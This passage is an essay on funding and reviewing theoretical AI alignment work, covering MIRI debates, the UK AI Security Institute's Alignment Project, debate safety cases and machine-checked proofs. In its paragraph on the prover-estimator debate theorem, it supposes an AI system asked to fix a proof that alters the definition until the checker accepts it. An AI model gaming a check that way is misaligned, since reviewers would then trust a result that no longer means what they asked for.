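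People still disagree about whether funders should have given more. In the online discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment, Wei Dai argued that extra money in 2016 would have paid for a small team's plan to build a self-improving AI. Ngo doubted that MIRI still had this plan by then, and replied that it would at least have failed gracefully, since its first step was to understand agents rather than spend heavily on systems that nobody understood. He answered critics who think intelligence is too messy for an elegant theory by saying that physics and biology also looked messy before Newton and Darwin. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but many subjects have stayed messy. Another participant, whose proof was the basis of the paper on cooperating FairBots, called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but saw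 little connection between it and the AI systems now in development.

### Judging theory when machines can write proofs

Funders of theoretical work can now refer to real systems, and some say in advance what they need from a theorem. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It invited proposals from experimental researchers and from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and published an agenda of open problems in each field. The institute therefore decides much of what is relevant before a proposal arrives, and specialists can concentrate on whether the mathematics is likely to work. How well this works depends on the agenda, and an unfashionable idea that fits none of the listed problems may have a harder time than MIRI had in 2016.

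A safety case can make a funding request more specific. Buhl and colleagues' sketch for debate identifies the claims that a theorem could support and leaves a gap where it needs evidence that most questions have stable arguments. A theorist can apply for money to find that evidence without having to persuade a reviewer that the whole programme matters. Funders can also respond to evidence faster than they could in 2016. ARIA cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI programme when ordinary commercial models began to acquire the skills ARIA had planned to pay for.

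Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers whether each paper's reasoning was sound and how hard the result would have been for someone else to obtain. If a proof is written in a language such as Lean, software can now check whether it is sound. As machine-written proofs spread, reviewers can learn less about the researchers from a result's difficulty, because an AI system may have done the hard part quickly. This matters little if Yudkowsky was right that difficulty was always a poor guide to value in this field.

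Reviewers still have to read the definitions. The first version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof, but an AI system told to repair it might have changed the definition until the checker accepted the proof. Someone would then have to decide whether the new definition still described arguments that people actually make. A checker would also accept a proof that an algorithm is a logical inductor even if the algorithm's first billion days of prices were nonsense, because the logical induction criterion allows this.

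As early as 2016, the reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper concentrated on what the result was for, because software had checked much of the logic. Fallenstein and Kumar had motivated their work with programs that install new versions of themselves, and the reviewer noted that they had not yet tried it on such a program.
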